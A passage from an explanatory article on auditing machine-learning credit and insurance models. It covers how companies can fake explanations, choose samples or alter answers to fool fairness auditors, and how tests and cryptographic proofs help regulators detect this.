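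| The weights and code | Extra classifiers that switch between rules; a model that doesn't reproduce the recorded decisions | A conveniently chosen seed; misleading behaviour learned by a network with no visible extra parts |

ICE curves and anomaly detection can sometimes reveal misleading predictions away from real data, but neither is certain to.

### A single explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a person who receives a single explanation to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour will give another reason, such as their shoes.

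A company can automatically hide discrimination when it explains a decision to someone. It makes the decision with a discriminatory model, then builds a second model, just for that person, that ignores the sensitive features but reaches the same decision, and explains the second model instead. Such a model always exists because, for any one person, exactly half of all yes-or-no models that ignore the sensitive features give the required answer.

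To hide a decision tree's use of sensitive features, the company only has to delete the tests on those features from the path it shows the applicant. Suppose a tree approves everyone under 60 but rejects older applicants who earn less than $30,000. A rejected 62-year-old who earns $25,000 would be told only that their income was too low. The explanation fits the decision and the applicant's details, so the applicant cannot detect the lie.

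If a company blames a loan refusal on income, but a 49-year-old with the same income and otherwise identical details gets the loan, income cannot be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair of applicants exists if and only if the model uses a sensitive feature. The test compares only decisions, so it works equally well without explanations. But it cannot detect discrimination through a permitted substitute, such as a postcode, because the two applicants would have the same postcode and be treated alike.

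Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit to see how hard these pairs are to find. They took 50 applicants and gave each one the sensitive features of the other 49 in turn. Changing employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together altered 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%.

They conclude that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction when changing all four features, and 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status. These figures seem too high, because the stated rates imply about 107 and 1,700 if the pairs are independent. Either number is unrealistic for a loan applicant but manageable for a regulator, unless the company limits queries. The networks tested were ordinary ones that happened to use the features slightly, and a model that relied heavily on sex would be exposed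 much sooner.

### Scoring the explanations

An auditor who can query a model might try to measure how good its explanations are. One common score, PGI, measures how much the prediction changes when the auditor alters the features that the explanation ranks highest. Another, PGU, measures the change when the auditor alters the lowest-ranked features, which should be small if the explanation is good.

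Rawal and colleagues applied PGI and PGU to the same ten switching-model comparisons in which their AXE check identified the true sensitive feature. PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. On German Credit, with a model built to fool LIME, PGI scored the decoy feature higher (0.148) than the true one (0.032).

PGI and PGU fail because, like LIME and SHAP, they query synthetic inputs. Many of PGU's failures were near ties, such as −0.481 against −0.479 (higher is better), so it mostly failed to distinguish the two features. AXE avoids this problem but needs trustworthy data.

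### Samples chosen by the company

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measured how far a company can mislead an auditor by choosing the data. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, the lower of two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher. Regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. A supervisory authority with the full dataset then runs seven statistical tests to check whether the company's sample is representative.

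The company in this experiment knows the tests. It tries several ways of altering or reweighting the data and draws 100 samples from each altered version. It then keeps the sample with the highest ratio among those that pass all seven tests. The table shows the best result for samples containing 10% or 20% of the full dataset.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
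|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company reached 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, even with the larger samples. Two of these had true ratios close to 0.7, so they needed only small changes. In the bank data, only about 1% of rows are fraudulent, so changing a few rows can shift the ratio considerably. The tests easily caught methods that altered people's characteristics. Methods that reweighted real rows, or replaced some with copies of others, were harder to detect.

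More tests also produce more false alarms. Each test wrongly rejects an honest sample about 5% of the time, so seven independent tests would reject about 30% of honest samples. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap. An authority that holds the full dataset can avoid the problem by calculating the ratio itself, or by drawing the auditor's sample.

### Companies that treat the auditor differently

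So far, the auditor has received the model's real answers. A company that recognises the auditor's queries can change its answers to them and still treat its customers unfairly.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who already knows the correct answers to some of the queries. If the company's answers contain too many errors, the auditor concludes that the company has altered them. The auditor has to keep this knowledge secret, because a company that knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept can choose one that also looks fair.

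Suppose an auditor submits records for 1,000 people, half from each of two groups. The company's real model returns yes for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, with 150 errors in total. To show 50% for both groups, the company has to change 100 answers. If 85 of those were correct, errors rise to 220, which may look suspicious. But if the company changes the model's least confident answers, and only 60 of those were correct, errors rise to 170.

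The test also works only if the rates in the correct answers differ between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the rates are equal, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation, because making the company's answers more equal across groups also brings them closer to the correct ones.

In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The team then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap a company could hide fell to nearly zero for detecting smiles, a task models do accurately, but in the other cases companies could still hide some unfairness. The auditor allowed no more errors than the best model the team had trained made, a limit strict enough to flag an honest company with a slightly less accurate model.

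A company can also answer the audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it can add if it has to keep only the audited answers unchanged. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap between groups if reversed, B the number of people audited, and s the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least

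(N − B)/s.

For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have approval rates of 60% and 40%. Without an audit, the company could raise the gap from 0.2 to 1 by approving the 400 rejected members of the first group and rejecting the 400 approved members of the second, so N is 800. If the auditor checks the best possible 100 people, the company can still raise the gap to 0.9, because each audited answer prevents only one of these changes. If the auditor has to pick 50 people from each group, and the gap in the sample has to be within 0.05 of the true gap, the company can reach about 0.94.

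These results assume a model that can memorise a separate answer for each person. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the companies managed less manipulation than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced it without eliminating it. A gap of 0.9 would also be obvious to anyone who measured real decisions after the audit, so the result is mainly an argument against relying on a single inspection.

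### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

A cryptographic commitment can stop a company from secretly changing its model. The company publishes a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot later find different weights that match it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine the two so that a bank can prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly:

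1. The bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends their details and another random number. The sum of the two numbers determines which points LIME samples, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns a prediction, an explanation and a proof.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof covers the sampled points, the model's prediction at each one, and the linear model that LIME fits to those predictions. Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the bank proves only that the result is close to the best possible fit. To do this, it supplies a second calculation that gives a lower limit on the error of any fit. If the bank's fit has an error of 10.02 and the lower limit is 10.00, the fit is at most 0.02 worse than the best one.

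Yadav and colleagues tested this on small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, using 300 sampled points per explanation. The bank needed up to 1.5 minutes to create each proof on a server with 64 processors, although the software did not explicitly run in parallel. The customer could check the 13-kilobyte proof in about 0.12 seconds. Converting the weights to a format that the proof software accepts lowered accuracy by about 1%.

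A variant called BorderLIME explains the nearest point it finds where the decision changes, which can be more informative for someone far from that boundary. Each BorderLIME proof took almost five minutes. A network of this size with 14 inputs has only about 530 weights, so these times are weak evidence of how long proofs would take for large models.

The method would stop the bouncer's trick, because the bank could no longer invent a new model for each explanation. It would also stop a bank from rerunning LIME until it got a convenient result. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help if the committed model is itself misleading. If a network were trained to hide its use of gender from LIME, the bank could still prove that it had computed the resulting false explanation correctly.

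One proposal is to add a proof of how the bank trained the model. An auditor could use it to detect a hidden penalty in the training loss only if they knew which training procedure the bank was supposed to follow. The proof also would not show that the bank had tried 20 seeds and kept the best. A similar proof for a partial dependence plot would have to include a commitment to the reference data, and the bank could still commit to altered data.

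### Whether to rely on explanations at all

Bordt and colleagues, whom Yadav and colleagues quote, call explanations computed after training "highly problematic in an adversarial context". One response is to keep using these explanations as one kind of evidence among several, as the NAIC guidance does. Another is to require models that people can understand directly, and to judge those models by their measured effects on different groups.

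Explanations are most worth keeping in audits when they count against the company. A company has little reason to fake a plot showing that its model relies on race, so such a plot deserves investigation unless it came from someone trying to discredit the company. Explanations can also reveal honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud. A regulator who sees an implausible curve for an unfamiliar variable can ask about it whether or not the insurer understood the problem.

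A reassuring plot is weak evidence, and adding more plots may not help, because a single change to how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data can distort both a partial dependence plot and a SHAP attribution. Comparing actual prices across age groups is a better independent check.

Interpretable models don't need a separate explanation. In California's system, the regulator can read each multiplier and calculate its weight. A company would find it hard to hide a factor, but could still easily use a permitted factor as a substitute for a forbidden one. A simple model may also predict less accurately. The difference varies from case to case, and a regulator can ask the company to measure it.

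Comparing outcomes by group has weaknesses too. The auditor needs to know who belongs to each group, and the company may select the data or change its answers during the audit. A gap in outcomes also doesn't show what caused it, as in the car-insurance example.

The second approach is safer when a company stands to gain from misleading the auditor and the decisions have serious consequences. The auditor should start with recorded decisions that the company did not select, and ask why a simpler model would not be accurate enough. If the company still needs a complex model, explanations can help the auditor decide what to investigate, but a harmless-looking explanation should not be enough for approval.
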